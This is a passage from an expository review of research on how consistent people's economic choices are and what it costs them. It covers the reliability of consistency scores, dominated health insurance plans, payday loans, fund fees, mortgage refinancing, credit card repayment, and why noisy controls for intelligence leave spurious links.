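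For the Dutch panel, Nitsch and colleagues found a reliability of 0.50 for the CCEI and 0.16 for the Houtman-Maks index. By a common guideline, reliability below 0.5 is poor and 0.75 or more is good. They compared two halves of each person's choices, so the estimates are for a test of about 12 choices instead of 25. The usual correction for test length, 2r/(1 + r), raises the CCEI figure to about 0.67, but this is only a rough estimate because the correction is meant for averages and the CCEI isn't an average.

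Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability mainly to small differences between people, since most participants scored near the top. If true scores and errors each have a standard deviation of 0.05, half the variance in measured scores comes from true differences between people, and the reliability is 0.5. If the true scores were spread twice as widely and the errors stayed the same, the reliability would be 0.8.

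Nitsch and colleagues also let people revise some of their choices, and reliability did not improve. But the revisions did not make people more consistent either, so the errors may have remained. This may be because participants saw their earlier choices without any explanation of how they conflicted.

### Why published links could be too small or too large

Noise in a score weakens its correlation with anything else. The standard formula for this weakening, called attenuation, is

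observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome).

Suppose consistency has a true correlation of 0.30 with wealth, researchers measure wealth perfectly, and the consistency score has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation would be 0.30 × √0.4, or about 0.19, and the score would explain under 4 percent of the variation in wealth instead of 9 percent. If the wealth data had a reliability of 0.7, the correlation would fall further, to about 0.16.

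The Dutch estimate of 20 percent more wealth per standard deviation of CCEI could be too low for this reason. Correcting it for a reliability between 0.50 and 0.67 gives roughly 25 to 29 percent, if we ignore the other variables in the regression. Error in control variables such as intelligence can have the opposite effect and make consistency look more important than it is. The correction doesn't strengthen the evidence for a link, because it also widens the confidence interval, from 3 to 39 percent to about 5 to 59 percent at a reliability of 0.50. Noise also can't explain every weak result, since the scores from supermarkets and experiments were less related than noise alone would predict.

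Selective publication can outweigh attenuation. Suppose many teams look for the correlation of 0.19, each with 60 participants. A correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so only about three teams in ten will find a significant link, and their estimates will average about 0.33. If journals publish only those studies, the average published correlation will be higher than the true 0.30, despite the attenuation. With 500 participants per team, nearly all would find a significant link, and their estimates would average close to 0.19.

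The same thing can happen within a study if researchers try several consistency scores and outcomes, then emphasize the combination with the strongest link. The Dutch researchers reported their weaker results too, but readers of other studies can't always tell what was tried. Registering the analysis in advance would limit this selection. Testing each participant twice would show how much attenuation to correct for, but Nitsch and colleagues found that few, and perhaps none, of the relevant studies report how reliable their scores are.

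## Dominated health insurance plans

Consistency scores combine many choices and are very noisy. Some health insurance menus allow a more direct test. A single choice can be worse than another available option whatever the buyer's health or attitude to risk, and researchers can calculate the loss from the prices.

A premium is what a person pays for insurance whether or not they fall ill. A deductible is the amount they must pay toward their medical bills each year before the insurer starts paying. Plans with lower deductibles normally have higher premiums, so which plan is cheaper depends on how much care the person needs.

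Suppose an employer offers two plans that cover the same doctors and treatments and pay all bills above the deductible. The high-deductible plan has a $1,000 annual premium and a $1,000 deductible. The low-deductible plan has a $1,700 annual premium and a $500 deductible.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost, high deductible | Total cost, low deductible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | $1,700 | $700 |
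| $500 | $1,500 | $2,200 | $700 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,200 | $200 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $2,200 | $200 |

The low-deductible plan is dominated because it costs 700 dollars more in premiums and saves at most 500 dollars in medical bills. If its premium were 1,300 dollars, it would cost a healthy person 300 dollars more than the other plan and save a sick person 200 dollars, so either plan could be a sensible choice.

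### The employer in *Choose to Lose*

Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of a large American firm that offered 48 health plans, which differed only in their premiums, deductibles and other cost-sharing terms. At the firm's prices, nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated by an otherwise identical plan with a high one.

Most of the employees chose a dominated plan. Their excess spending equaled 24 percent of the premiums of the plans they chose, or 360 dollars a year on a premium of 1,500 dollars. Low earners, older workers and women were more likely to choose dominated plans. Most employees did not move to a cheaper plan the following year.

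To test whether people chose badly because a menu of 48 plans is confusing, Bhargava and colleagues ran experiments with hypothetical choices among four to twelve plans that differed in only one or two features. Dominated plans remained popular, so the size of the menu was not the main problem. The researchers also tested whether people understood the costs and simply disliked high deductibles. They concluded that most of the mistakes came from a poor understanding of insurance. For example, someone who expects large medical bills may pick a low deductible without checking whether the extra premium is more than the lower deductible could save.

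No money depended on the experimental choices, so some participants may have been careless. But the employees had made the same kind of mistake with their own money.

### How common dominated plans are

Dominated plans are also common outside the firm in *Choose to Lose*. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) used a national survey of American employers to estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates the lower-deductible plan at roughly half of the firms that offer both.

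That figure combines two standards. In a draft of the same paper, Liu and Sydnor (2020) give details for 331 firms in 2015. At 37 percent of them, employees faced a dominated choice in the strict sense, because the high-deductible plan cost them less at every level of medical spending, as in the example above. The 53 percent figure also includes firms where the high-deductible plan cost more at some middle levels of spending, but anyone who dislikes risk should still prefer it, given how medical bills are typically distributed.

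At those firms, an employee with typical medical risks could expect to save an average of 1,121 dollars a year by taking the high-deductible plan. On average, 47 percent of employees did so, compared with 25 percent at firms where the two plans presented an ordinary trade-off. Employees therefore responded somewhat to the better terms, but most still had a lower-deductible plan. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) cites several earlier studies in which many people chose dominated health plans and overpaid for coverage.

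Employers can create such menus without meaning to. Healthy people tend to choose high deductibles, so those plans have low average medical costs. If the employer bases each plan's premium on its members' average costs, the low-deductible plan becomes expensive both because it covers more and because its members are sicker. Liu and Sydnor found slightly more support for this explanation than for the idea that employers deliberately favour high-deductible plans, though some clearly do.

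For their estimates, Liu and Sydnor assume that a firm's high-deductible plan gives access to doctors at least as good as those in its other plan, which earlier studies suggest is usually true. They also assume that the money many employers pay into an account for employees with high deductibles is equivalent to a lower premium or lower medical bills, but some employees may find the accounts a nuisance or not know about the money.

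| How the employee regards the account | Share of firms where the high-deductible plan strictly dominates |
|---|---|
| No trouble to use | 37% |
| A nuisance worth $78 a year | 31% |
| A nuisance worth $1,110 a year | 4% |
| Ignores the employer's payments (284 firms with one type of account) | 12% |

The two nuisance values come from an earlier study by Handel and Kolstad. The higher one is hard to accept as the actual cost of paperwork, since at 25 dollars an hour it equals 44 hours a year, but it may fairly describe how much trouble some employees expect. Employees might also pick the other plan because they ignore the employer's payments, but then they would be mistaken about the terms and would still lose the money.

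### Deductibles across the Dutch population

The largest study of who chooses badly, *The Social Determinants of Choice Quality* (Handel, Kolstad and colleagues, 2022), links the health insurance choices of about 12 million Dutch adults to their tax, education and medical records. In 2015 everyone had a deductible of at least 375 euros and could raise it to as much as 875 euros. Raising it by the full 500 euros typically lowered the yearly premium by about 250 euros.

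The standard deductible is not strictly dominated, because it saves 250 euros overall for a person with large medical bills. Handel and colleagues therefore had to predict each person's costs. Few people have yearly costs between 375 and 875 euros, so the choice is close to a simple bet. If π is the probability that costs stay below 375 euros, the expected gain from the higher deductible is

250 − 500 × (1 − π) = 500π − 250,

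which is positive when π is above 0.5. The researchers estimated π from past medical spending, age, income and other information available before the choice, and checked the predictions against people's actual costs.

By this standard, about 60 percent of adults would have been better off with a higher deductible, but only about 9 percent chose one. Even in the healthiest group, only 17 percent added the extra 500 euros to their deductible. Some of those who declined had a 90 percent chance of low costs, so they gave up a certain saving of 250 euros to avoid an expected loss of about 50 euros.

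Among healthy people, those with more education were much more likely to take the higher deductible. In the healthiest tenth, 10 percent of people who had not finished high school took it, compared with about 23 percent of those with a college degree and 30 percent of those with an advanced degree. Almost nobody who was likely to be ill took it, whatever their education, so a general preference for high deductibles among educated people does not explain the difference.

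The next table compares predictably healthy people after the researchers held other traits constant.

| Comparison | Difference in taking the higher deductible |
|---|---|
| More than a college degree, against less than high school | +18 points |
| College degree, against less than high school | +13 points |
| Trained in statistics, against most other fields | +21 points |
| Trained in security, against the general population | −6 points |
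| Top quarter of net worth, against bottom quarter | +6 points |
| Top quarter of income, against bottom quarter | +4 points |
| Over 2,000 euros in liquid savings, against less | +2 points |

People trained in mathematics, physics and philosophy also did well. People in analytic professions, such as business services and insurance, adjusted their deductibles more closely to their predicted health, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU. These associations don't establish that schooling itself improves the choice.

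The published version of *The socioeconomic distribution of choice quality* (Handel, Kolstad and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best 5 percent of decision makers have almost three times the household income of the worst 5 percent. In the 2022 draft, net worth was about 250,000 euros in the best group and 5,000 in the worst. But the draft ranks people by how well it predicts they will choose, using traits that include income and wealth, so part of the gap comes from the ranking method.

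Bad deductible choices also cost far too little to produce such differences in wealth. Handel and colleagues estimate that putting everyone in the right deductible would be worth an average of 58 to 69 euros per person a year. Over 40 years, that adds up to less than 2,800 euros before interest. If poor choices explain much of the gap in wealth, the same people must be making larger mistakes in other decisions.

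### The dispute over Medicare drug plans

In 2006 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, began offering drug coverage through private insurers. The typical person could choose from more than 40 stand-alone plans. *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2011) used pharmacy records to calculate what each person would have paid under each available plan.

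Drug plans differ in brand and service as well as cost, so a more expensive plan isn't necessarily a mistake. Abaluck and Gruber therefore fitted a model of what people seemed to value. In simplified form, it is

value of a plan = −a × premium − b × expected drug costs − c × variance of those costs + value of other features.

A dollar of premium and a dollar spent at the pharmacy both leave a person one dollar poorer, so *a* and *b* should be equal. People who dislike risk should have a positive *c*. Financial features such as the deductible should matter only through their effect on the person's own costs and risk.

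The choices failed all three tests. People gave much more weight to premiums than to expected drug costs and almost no weight to variance. They also paid for financial features that did little for them, as when someone with small drug bills pays extra for coverage of large ones. Abaluck and Gruber describe the variance result as more sensitive to the details of the model than the other two. They estimated that welfare would have been 27 percent higher if everyone had chosen rationally.

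Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016), in a comment with the same title, objected that a model without psychological biases could also explain the choices. If people value something a model measures badly, such as an insurer's reputation, they can look biased when they are getting what they want. Ketcham and colleagues tested whether each choice satisfied basic axioms of consumer theory, without assuming a particular formula for preferences. Assuming people knew all the relevant facts, 79 percent of the decisions from 2006 to 2010 satisfied the axioms.

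Abaluck and Gruber (2016) replied that such tests are inherently prone to miss mistakes. Suppose one plan costs 400 dollars more than another and has a slightly better service rating. Someone who picks the more expensive plan can pass the test without ever looking at the rating, because a person could care enough about service to pay that much. They also reported that their model passed the checks Ketcham and colleagues had proposed and fitted the data better overall than a standard expected utility model.

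The two sides are partly measuring different things. The 79 percent is the share of choices that some acceptable preferences could explain. The 27 percent is a loss calculated from one estimated set of preferences, which requires much stronger assumptions. Researchers know premiums exactly but have to estimate what people expected to spend on drugs, and errors in that estimate would make people seem to care too little about drug costs. Abaluck and Gruber checked for this problem, but no check can cover every expectation or taste a model might have missed.

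Most of this argument does not apply to a strictly dominated health plan. In the example of the two plans, the low-deductible plan costs more in every case, so nobody needs to predict the buyer's medical bills or estimate their attitude to risk. The Dutch evidence does require a prediction of each person's health, but it gives nearly the same answer for any plausible attitude to risk.

### When a dominated plan might make sense

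Strict dominance is based on yearly totals, but some people have good reason to care about when they pay. A worker with no savings who has an accident in January must come up with 1,000 dollars under the high-deductible plan in the example and 500 under the low-deductible plan. The low-deductible plan's extra premium is about 58 dollars a month, so it takes nine months to exceed the 500 dollars saved. For someone who would otherwise miss the rent, the low-deductible plan could be the better choice even though it is dominated.

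Cash-flow problems don't seem to explain most of the choices, though. Four fifths of the Dutch sample had more than 2,000 euros in savings, and having that much made little difference to a healthy person's choice. Low earners in *Choose to Lose* may have had smaller savings, but people made similar choices in the experiments, where they had no bills to pay.

Inertia is a better explanation in the Netherlands, where a policy renews automatically if the customer does nothing. It can also explain why so few of the American employees switched in the second year. But inertia can't explain the experimental choices, since the participants had no existing plan to keep.

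Comparing plans also takes time, and the average Dutch adult had only about 145 euros at stake, so a busy person could reasonably ignore the decision. But when Handel and colleagues simulated people who weigh the benefits of paying attention against the effort it takes, the results did not fit the actual choices well. A combination of switching costs and poor information about health risks fit better. In the United States, an expected saving of more than 1,000 dollars would justify several evenings of reading, although employees may not know how much they could save until they have compared the plans.

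The standard Dutch deductible limits the cost of a bad year, and some people pay for that peace of mind. But even very strong risk aversion raises the probability at which the higher deductible becomes worthwhile only from 0.50 to 0.56. If illness also cost the person 1,000 euros in income, the threshold would be 0.78, which is still below the probability of 0.90 for some people who kept the standard deductible.

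A strictly dominated plan costs more even in the worst year, at 2,200 dollars instead of 2,000 in the example. A person who understands this may still prefer a higher fixed payment to an unexpected bill, and then the choice isn't a mistake by their own standards. The experiments in *Choose to Lose* suggest that few people who choose dominated plans have reasoned this way.

### Shorter menus and better advice

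More recent evidence from China suggests that adding even a third option can lead to more dominated choices. *The Downside of More*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, studied a private insurer that expanded its renewal menu from two plans to three in July 2020 and cut it back to two in January 2021. Many customers' existing plan covered less than a newer plan and, because the newer one was discounted, also cost more.

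The researchers compared customers who renewed within 14 days before and after each change. Adding a plan raised the share of dominated choices by 8.4 percentage points, from 16.1 percent. The later reduction lowered it by 11.0 points, from 22.5 percent. Nearly all of the effect occurred among less experienced customers.

Adding a third plan also changed how many plans were dominated. For more than half of the customers, the number rose from one of two to two of three, so even random choice would have produced more mistakes. But Liu and colleagues found that customers with exactly one dominated plan on each menu also made more mistakes with three plans, which supports the explanation that people found the longer menu harder. The Chinese plans differed in about 20 features, which may be why menu size mattered more than in the American experiments.

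The insurer also gave some of its agents an AI decision tool and trained them to help customers choose. On the three-plan menu, this lowered the share of dominated choices by 22.1 percentage points, from 29.4 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 43 points. It had no detectable effect on the two-plan menu. Because the agents received the training and the tool together, the study can't separate their effects.

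Information has helped in the United States as well. Abaluck and Gruber describe a field experiment by Kling and colleagues, who told Medicare patients what each drug plan would cost them based on their own prescriptions. Those patients were more likely to switch plans and had lower costs.

A default could help people who never look at the information. For the Netherlands, Handel and colleagues propose automatically assigning each person the deductible that suits their predicted health, and their estimated gain of 58 to 69 euros comes from this policy. The Dutch system instead offers the higher deductible and lets people choose, which leaves them only 7 or 8 euros a year better off on average than if it were not offered.

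## Costly mistakes in borrowing, saving and investing

Many people choose dominated insurance plans, but the insurance studies didn't measure how consistently those people chose elsewhere. In *Misfortune and Mistake*, Carvalho, Olafsson and Silverman (2024) linked people's consistency scores from an experiment to their bank records in Iceland to find out who takes out payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive. Studies of mistakes with pensions, funds, credit cards and mortgages had no consistency scores, but they give a better idea of what such mistakes cost and why people make them.

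### Payday loans in Iceland

An Icelander can get a payday loan online or by text message within minutes. One lender's 2018 contract charged about 68 dollars to borrow 200 dollars for 30 days. That is 34 percent for one month, which compounds to about 3,445 percent a year. Overdrafts, the most common form of revolving consumer debt in Iceland, cost about 12 percent a year, or 2 dollars for the same loan.

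The bank records come from an app that shows people all their accounts in one place. Of the 12,747 users with good records, 717 took at least one payday loan over about six years, and the median borrower took 10.

About 1,700 users also took part in an online experiment with real money. In 15 rounds, they divided about 5 dollars among two or five assets. The payoffs depended on whether a ball drawn from an urn was black or white, and both colours were equally likely. In another 15 rounds, they knew that eight of the ten balls were the same colour, but not which colour.

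Carvalho and colleagues call the resulting score decision-making ability. They used the CCEI for the task with unknown odds, and a stricter score that also penalizes dominated choices for the task with known odds. For the half of participants who could take a fixed sum instead of investing, this part of the score counted only dominated choices. The researchers ranked everyone on each task and, in effect, averaged the two ranks. Because the final score combines loops and dominated choices, we can't tell from the results which matters more for borrowing.

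The lowest-scoring fifth of participants borrowed 45 percent of all the payday loan money. The lowest tenth borrowed 29 percent, and the highest tenth about 1 percent.

The figure of 45 percent is quite uncertain, because only about 5 percent of the participants, roughly 80 people, had taken a payday loan. In slides on an earlier version of the study, Carvalho and colleagues put the share at 53 percent, using a score that also covered choices between earlier and later payments. The difference between the two figures equals the combined borrowing of about six average borrowers.

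With income, schooling, age and sex held constant, people who scored 10 percentiles higher took 0.21 fewer loans, where the average was 0.94 loans. The difference fell to 0.16 when the researchers also controlled for impatience, attitude to risk and how much money people had available. The 95 percent confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 0.02 to 0.30. The researchers did not control for intelligence test results, so the score may partly reflect general reasoning ability.

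A survey of 2,954 Americans who had done the same experiment as the Dutch panel gave a similar result. Ranking 10 percentiles higher was associated with a 0.42 percentage point lower chance of having had a payday loan in the past year. About 5 percent of people had one in that period. The matching figure for Iceland, over six years, was 0.36 percentage points and not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

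### Borrowing because there is no cash

A very expensive payday loan can still be sensible for someone with no other way to pay for food or rent. The day before borrowing, the median payday borrower in Iceland could have covered only five more days of normal spending from savings, overdraft and credit cards combined. But a quarter of borrowers could have covered more than three weeks. For them, the loan was close to a dominated choice, because they could have borrowed the same money for much less.

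A shortage of cash predicted borrowing about three times as strongly as the experimental score did. People who ranked 10 percentiles higher on available money took 0.47 fewer loans. In the better-off half of the sample, almost nobody took payday loans, whatever their score. In the other half, people with below-average scores took three times as many loans as people with above-average scores. Poor decision-making may therefore lead to payday loans only when people have little money available.

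Borrowers' spending showed little sign of a crisis before the loans. It was about 95 percent of its usual level in the month before and fell to 80 percent in the last two days. On the day the money arrived, their spending on alcohol, eating out, entertainment and gambling more than doubled, and so did their other spending. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that at least a small part of the money went on things that could have waited.

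### A check using declined payments

People with low scores may have fewer friends or relatives who can lend them money, so they could have good reasons, not visible in the bank records, for using payday loans. To test this, Carvalho and colleagues looked at a fee that seems impossible to justify. When a debit card purchase would take an Icelandic customer over their overdraft limit, the bank refuses the payment and charges a fee, typically about $7.50. The researchers call this an "unambiguous mistake" because the customer gets nothing for the fee.

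Low scorers paid this fee more often. The average was 2.43 fees, and with the same controls, ranking 10 percentiles lower was associated with 0.17 more. This supports the view that the experiment measures a skill people use in real life. It doesn't establish that the payday loans were mistakes, because the same people could both have no other lender and lose track of their balance.

The fee for a refused payment also doesn't necessarily show that a customer's preferences conflict. A customer who knows that the bank will refuse the payment has no reason to try, but one who is unsure of their balance might reasonably try the card, since it will often work. In that case, the fee is evidence only of poor record-keeping.

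### Mistaken beliefs about funds and houses

Some people lose money because they misunderstand what they are buying. An index fund holds the shares that make up a market index, such as the S&P 500, which covers large American companies. Two funds that follow the same index earn almost the same return before fees, so an investor who wants only the return should pick the one with the lower fees.

Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010), in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, gave 730 Harvard staff, Harvard college students and Wharton business students a hypothetical 10,000 dollars to divide among four real S&P 500 funds. Participants' pay depended on how the funds later performed. Each of the 391 staff members could expect to lose 94 dollars by choosing the most expensive portfolio instead of the cheapest. The fund companies gave participants no advice or other services, so better service could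 not be a reason to pay more.

Almost nobody minimized fees. People who received only the funds' official documents paid more than they needed to by the following amounts, as a share of the money invested:

- Harvard staff, 2.01 percent
- college students, 1.22 percent
- business students, 1.12 percent

Some participants also received a single page listing each fund's fees in dollars. Even then, 90 percent of the staff and college students and 81 percent of the business students failed to minimize fees. Many relied on each fund's average return since it opened. Those returns differed mainly because the funds had opened at different times, and the researchers had chosen the funds so that those with higher fees also had higher past returns.

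Choi, Laibson and Madrian conclude that the main cause was a poor understanding of investing. Participants who knew more about finance paid lower fees, and those who paid high fees were less confident in their choice. Someone who always picks the fund with the best past return follows a consistent rule, but the rule rests on a false belief about what past returns predict.

Homeowners who borrow against their house can also lose money by misjudging its value. In *The Age of Reason*, Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2009) studied an American lender that set interest rates according to the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, in three bands (up to 80 percent, 80 to 90 percent, and above 90 percent). Borrowers first estimated the house's value, and the lender then made its own estimate. If a borrower's estimate was too high, the lender could move them to a more expensive band.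 If it was too low, the loan officer could leave them in the more expensive band they had asked for.

About 24 percent of people taking a home equity loan and 18 percent of those opening a credit line misestimated their home's value by enough to put them in the wrong loan-to-value band. The mistake raised their interest rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points on loans and 1.5 points on credit lines. Younger and older borrowers made it more often than middle-aged ones. Among people who avoided it, interest rates hardly varied with age.

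### Delay and inattention

Many American employers add money to workers' 401(k) retirement accounts when the workers contribute. Younger workers may have good reason to forgo this money, because they usually pay a penalty for withdrawing it early. In *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011) therefore studied workers over 59½ at seven companies, who could withdraw money at any time without a penalty and keep what the employer had added.

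If an employer adds 50 cents for each dollar a worker pays into a retirement plan, a worker over 59½ can pay in 1,000 dollars, receive another 500, and withdraw all 1,500. Paying in too little to get the full employer contribution is therefore a dominated choice, unless the paperwork is a serious burden. At the average company, 36 percent of these workers paid in too little, and they gave up an average of 507 dollars a year, or 1.6 percent of their pay.

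The proportion ranged from 20 to 60 percent across companies in an earlier version of the study by Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2005), and some workers lost as much as 6 percent of their pay. Telling workers about the money they were missing did not raise their contributions. This counts against ignorance as the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because some workers may not have taken in the information. Delay is a plausible explanation, because a worker who means to fill in the form can always do it next month.

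Mortgages offer a better way to separate delay from inattention, because researchers can follow the same household as interest rates change. In Denmark, a homeowner with a fixed-rate mortgage can replace it with a cheaper one when rates fall. If they don't borrow extra, they can do this without a credit check, even if they owe more than the house is worth, and they can add the fees to the loan. Researchers can therefore nearly always rule out inability to refinance, which may be why an American homeowner fails to do so.

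Andersen, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Inaction in Household Finance*, followed Danish households with a single fixed-rate mortgage from 2009 to 2017. They calculated each household's incentive to refinance as

incentive = old interest rate − new interest rate − threshold.

The threshold is the smallest cut in the interest rate that makes refinancing worthwhile. It accounts for the fees, which were below 10,000 kroner (about 1,500 dollars), and the benefit of waiting in case rates fall further. Households commonly failed to refinance even when the available cut exceeded the threshold.

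Danish households often turned down a large saving from refinancing and later refinanced for a smaller one. At first sight this resembles the reversals in experiments, since the household rejected the better offer and accepted the worse one. Some households may find refinancing such a nuisance that they wait for a larger saving, but that alone doesn't explain why they would later accept a smaller saving than one they had turned down. Andersen and colleagues explain it by assuming that households consider refinancing only now and then. If a household has a 10 percent chance of considering it in any three-month period, there is a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) that it won't do so for a whole year, however large the saving.

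In the researchers' model, middle-aged and wealthy households act as if refinancing is a great nuisance, which could be reasonable if their time is valuable. Older, poorer and less educated households are less likely to consider refinancing at all, and they save less as a result. The researchers could see only whether people refinanced, not whether they had looked at interest rates, so the distinction between nuisance and inattention depends on the model.

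### A consistent rule that costs money

Credit card repayments make mistakes unusually easy to identify because the best choice doesn't depend on a person's patience or attitude to risk. Someone with debt on two cards should make the minimum payment on both, then put the rest of their repayment towards the card with the higher interest rate until they have paid it off.

Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?*, used records for 1.4 million people in Britain. Among those with debt on two cards, the interest rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points. After making the minimum payments, these people should have put 97.1 percent of their repayments towards the more expensive card, but they put 51.5 percent. They would have done about as well by ignoring interest rates. Ponce and colleagues found nearly the same pattern among cardholders in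 Mexico, where credit cards are much less common.

The share of money that people put toward the wrong card was no lower when the gap in interest rates was above 15 points or when they repaid as much as 800 pounds a month. Working out the best repayment takes effort that may not be worthwhile for small debts, but if that explained the mistakes, people with more at stake should have made fewer.

Many people instead seem to divide their repayments in proportion to what they owe on each card. For example, someone who owes 2,000 pounds on one card and 1,000 on the other might repay 200 and 100. This rule, which Gathergood and colleagues call balance matching, accounts for more than half of the predictable variation in repayments. They suggest that people use it because the balance is one of the most prominent figures on a card statement.

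People who follow this rule tend to keep following it, so their choices are predictable. They can choose a dominated option every time without contradicting themselves, like the person in the Dutch experiment who always bets on the same account.

### Learning from charges

People might correct such mistakes once they see what they are paying. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with balance transfers, in which a customer moves debt to a new card that charges a low rate for six to nine months. New purchases carried a high rate, and the bank applied payments to the transferred debt first, so the purchases kept accruing interest at the high rate. The best strategy was to move the debt and make no purchases on the new card until the transferred debt was paid off.

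About a third of customers did this from the start. Slightly more than a third used the card for purchases in every month of the offer. The rest used it for purchases at first but stopped within six months, perhaps because they noticed the interest charges. Agarwal and colleagues call this a "eureka" moment. The timing is consistent with customers learning from the charges, but some may have stopped for other reasons, such as having less to buy.

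The youngest and oldest customers were the most likely never to stop making the mistake. Across ten measures of credit costs and mistakes, including late fees and mortgage rates, people did best at around 53. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that experience grows with age while the ability to solve unfamiliar problems declines. They compared people of different ages at one time, so differences between generations could also explain part of the pattern. However, data from ten years earlier showed the same pattern for car loans and credit cards.

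People learn less from charges that don't show them what they did wrong. Someone who repays too much on the card with the lower interest rate pays interest on both cards, but the statements don't show how much a different split would have saved. Gathergood and colleagues followed people for ten months after they opened a card with a higher rate than their other one, and found no improvement in how they split their repayments. Workers who don't claim employer contributions aren't charged anything, so they have even less to learn from.

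### What the mistakes cost

The table shows the losses on a common scale. The first two rows use income figures from the studies. The other studies don't give comparable figures, so the remaining rows use the assumptions stated in the last column. The underlying records end in 2017 or earlier, so losses today may differ.

| Mistake | Yearly loss | Share of annual income |
|---|---|---|
| Payday loans in Iceland, median amount borrowed | about $125 in charges | 0.4% |
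| Unclaimed employer contributions | $507 | 1.6% |
| Expensive S&P 500 funds in the United States, 2007 | 0.12% of the money invested | 0.12%, if the investment equals a year's income |
| Debt on the wrong card, two cards | £65 | 0.2%, at an income of £40,000 |
| Debt on the wrong card, five cards | £248 | 0.6%, at an income of £40,000 |
| Home equity credit line, age 75 against age 50 | $265 | 0.7%, at an income of $40,000 |
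| Danish mortgage rate one point too high | 1% of the mortgage, before tax relief | 1.3% after tax relief, if the mortgage is twice the income |

The payday figure assumes every loan cost as much as the one in the 2018 contract. It also overstates the loss from mistakes, because many borrowers had no cheaper way to get the money. The figure for index funds comes from the whole American market and is much lower than the one from the experiment, where the researchers picked funds with widely varying fees. The credit card figures are the interest people would save by moving as much debt as possible to their cheapest card. For the worst-affected tenth of people with five cards, the saving was at least 927 pounds a year.

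Losses of this size could add up to a noticeable difference in wealth. For a household with an income of 36,000 euros, losing 450 euros a year is a loss of 1.25 percent of income, which is within the range in the table. If the household could have earned 2 percent above inflation on that money, after 30 years it would be about 18,000 euros poorer. In the Dutch panel, one standard deviation of CCEI is associated with roughly the same difference at median wealth.

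But such losses could explain the Dutch result only if people who scored one standard deviation lower lost that much more than others every year. The losses linked to low scores in Iceland are far smaller. With the full set of controls, someone at the 10th percentile took about 1.3 more payday loans over six years than someone at the 90th. At the price in the 2018 contract, those extra loans cost about 110 dollars, or 18 dollars a year. Low scorers may also lose more on pensions, funds and mortgages, where much larger sums are at stake, but the studies of those mistakes did not measure consistency.

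## Separating consistency from intelligence and schooling

People who reason well may choose more consistently and also end up richer, even if consistency does nothing for their wealth. Researchers usually control for this by adding an intelligence test score to the regression and checking whether consistency still predicts wealth. But it can still predict wealth even when intelligence explains the whole link, because no test measures intelligence perfectly.

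### What a noisy control leaves behind

Suppose ability is correlated at 0.4 with both people's consistency scores and their wealth, and consistency has no effect on wealth. Consistent people will still tend to be richer, with a correlation between consistency and wealth of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If researchers could hold ability itself constant, that correlation would disappear.

In practice they hold a test score constant. If the test has a reliability of 0.5, its correlation with consistency is 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28, and so is its correlation with wealth. The product of the two is 0.08, and the standardized coefficient on consistency is

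(0.16 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 0.087.

More than half of the original link remains, and all of it is spurious. The table shows how the remaining link changes with the test's reliability, and how often a study would report a statistically significant link.

| Reliability of the ability test | Coefficient left on consistency | Significant with 517 people | Significant with 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
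| No test | 0.16 | 96% | over 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 77% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 51% | over 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 13% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

A larger sample makes the false conclusion more likely because it makes the leftover link easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that this problem affects any field that relies on imperfect controls. In one of their examples, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. They simulated 120 summer days on which sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. The correlation disappeared when they controlled for the recorded temperature, but a correlation of 0.33 remained when they used people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, and the link was still significant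 after controlling for the ratings in 92 percent of the repetitions.

### The three puzzles in the Dutch panel

Choi and colleagues had limited data for ruling out intelligence as the explanation for their wealth result. The Dutch panel had a short version of Raven's matrices but no full intelligence test, and the researchers left the matrices out because people's answers hardly varied. They were left with the three reasoning puzzles, which only 467 of the 1,182 participants had taken.

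Puzzle scores had a correlation of 0.193 with the CCEI. Choi and colleagues conclude that neither measure can substitute for the other, but noise in both scores makes the underlying traits look less related than they are. If the reliability of the puzzles is 0.5 and that of the CCEI is between 0.50 and 0.67, the correlation between the traits is between 0.33 and 0.39.

About a fifth of the drop in the CCEI coefficient, from 1.35 to 1.18, came from a variable marking the people who had no test score. The scores themselves account for a drop of about 0.14. At most 467 of the 517 people in the regression had a score, and only about 200 did if the proportion was the same as among all participants. If everyone had taken the test, the drop due to the scores would have been between 0.15 and 0.35, and a perfectly reliable test would have roughly doubled it.

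By this rough calculation, the kind of reasoning the puzzles test could explain between a quarter and a half of the link between consistency and wealth. The remaining coefficient would be between about 0.65 and 1.05. With a standard error near the published 0.57, neither figure would be significant at the 5 percent level. Abilities that the puzzles don't test, such as vocabulary or memory, could explain more of the link. So intelligence might account for all of it, though the Dutch data don't show that it does.

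Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which allow for measurement error in each score when estimating how the underlying traits are related. These models need several measurements of each trait or a good estimate of each score's reliability.

### Inconsistency among seventeen biases

Stango and Zinman gave members of an American survey panel about an hour of tasks and questions, then repeated them three years later with the 845 people who remained. The survey covered 17 biases, including violations of GARP, along with four cognitive skills, patience, attitude to risk and personality. The researchers used the two rounds to correct the correlations for noise.

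People with better cognitive skills tended to show less bias, with an average correlation of −0.25. Education predicted bias poorly. Biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated groups.

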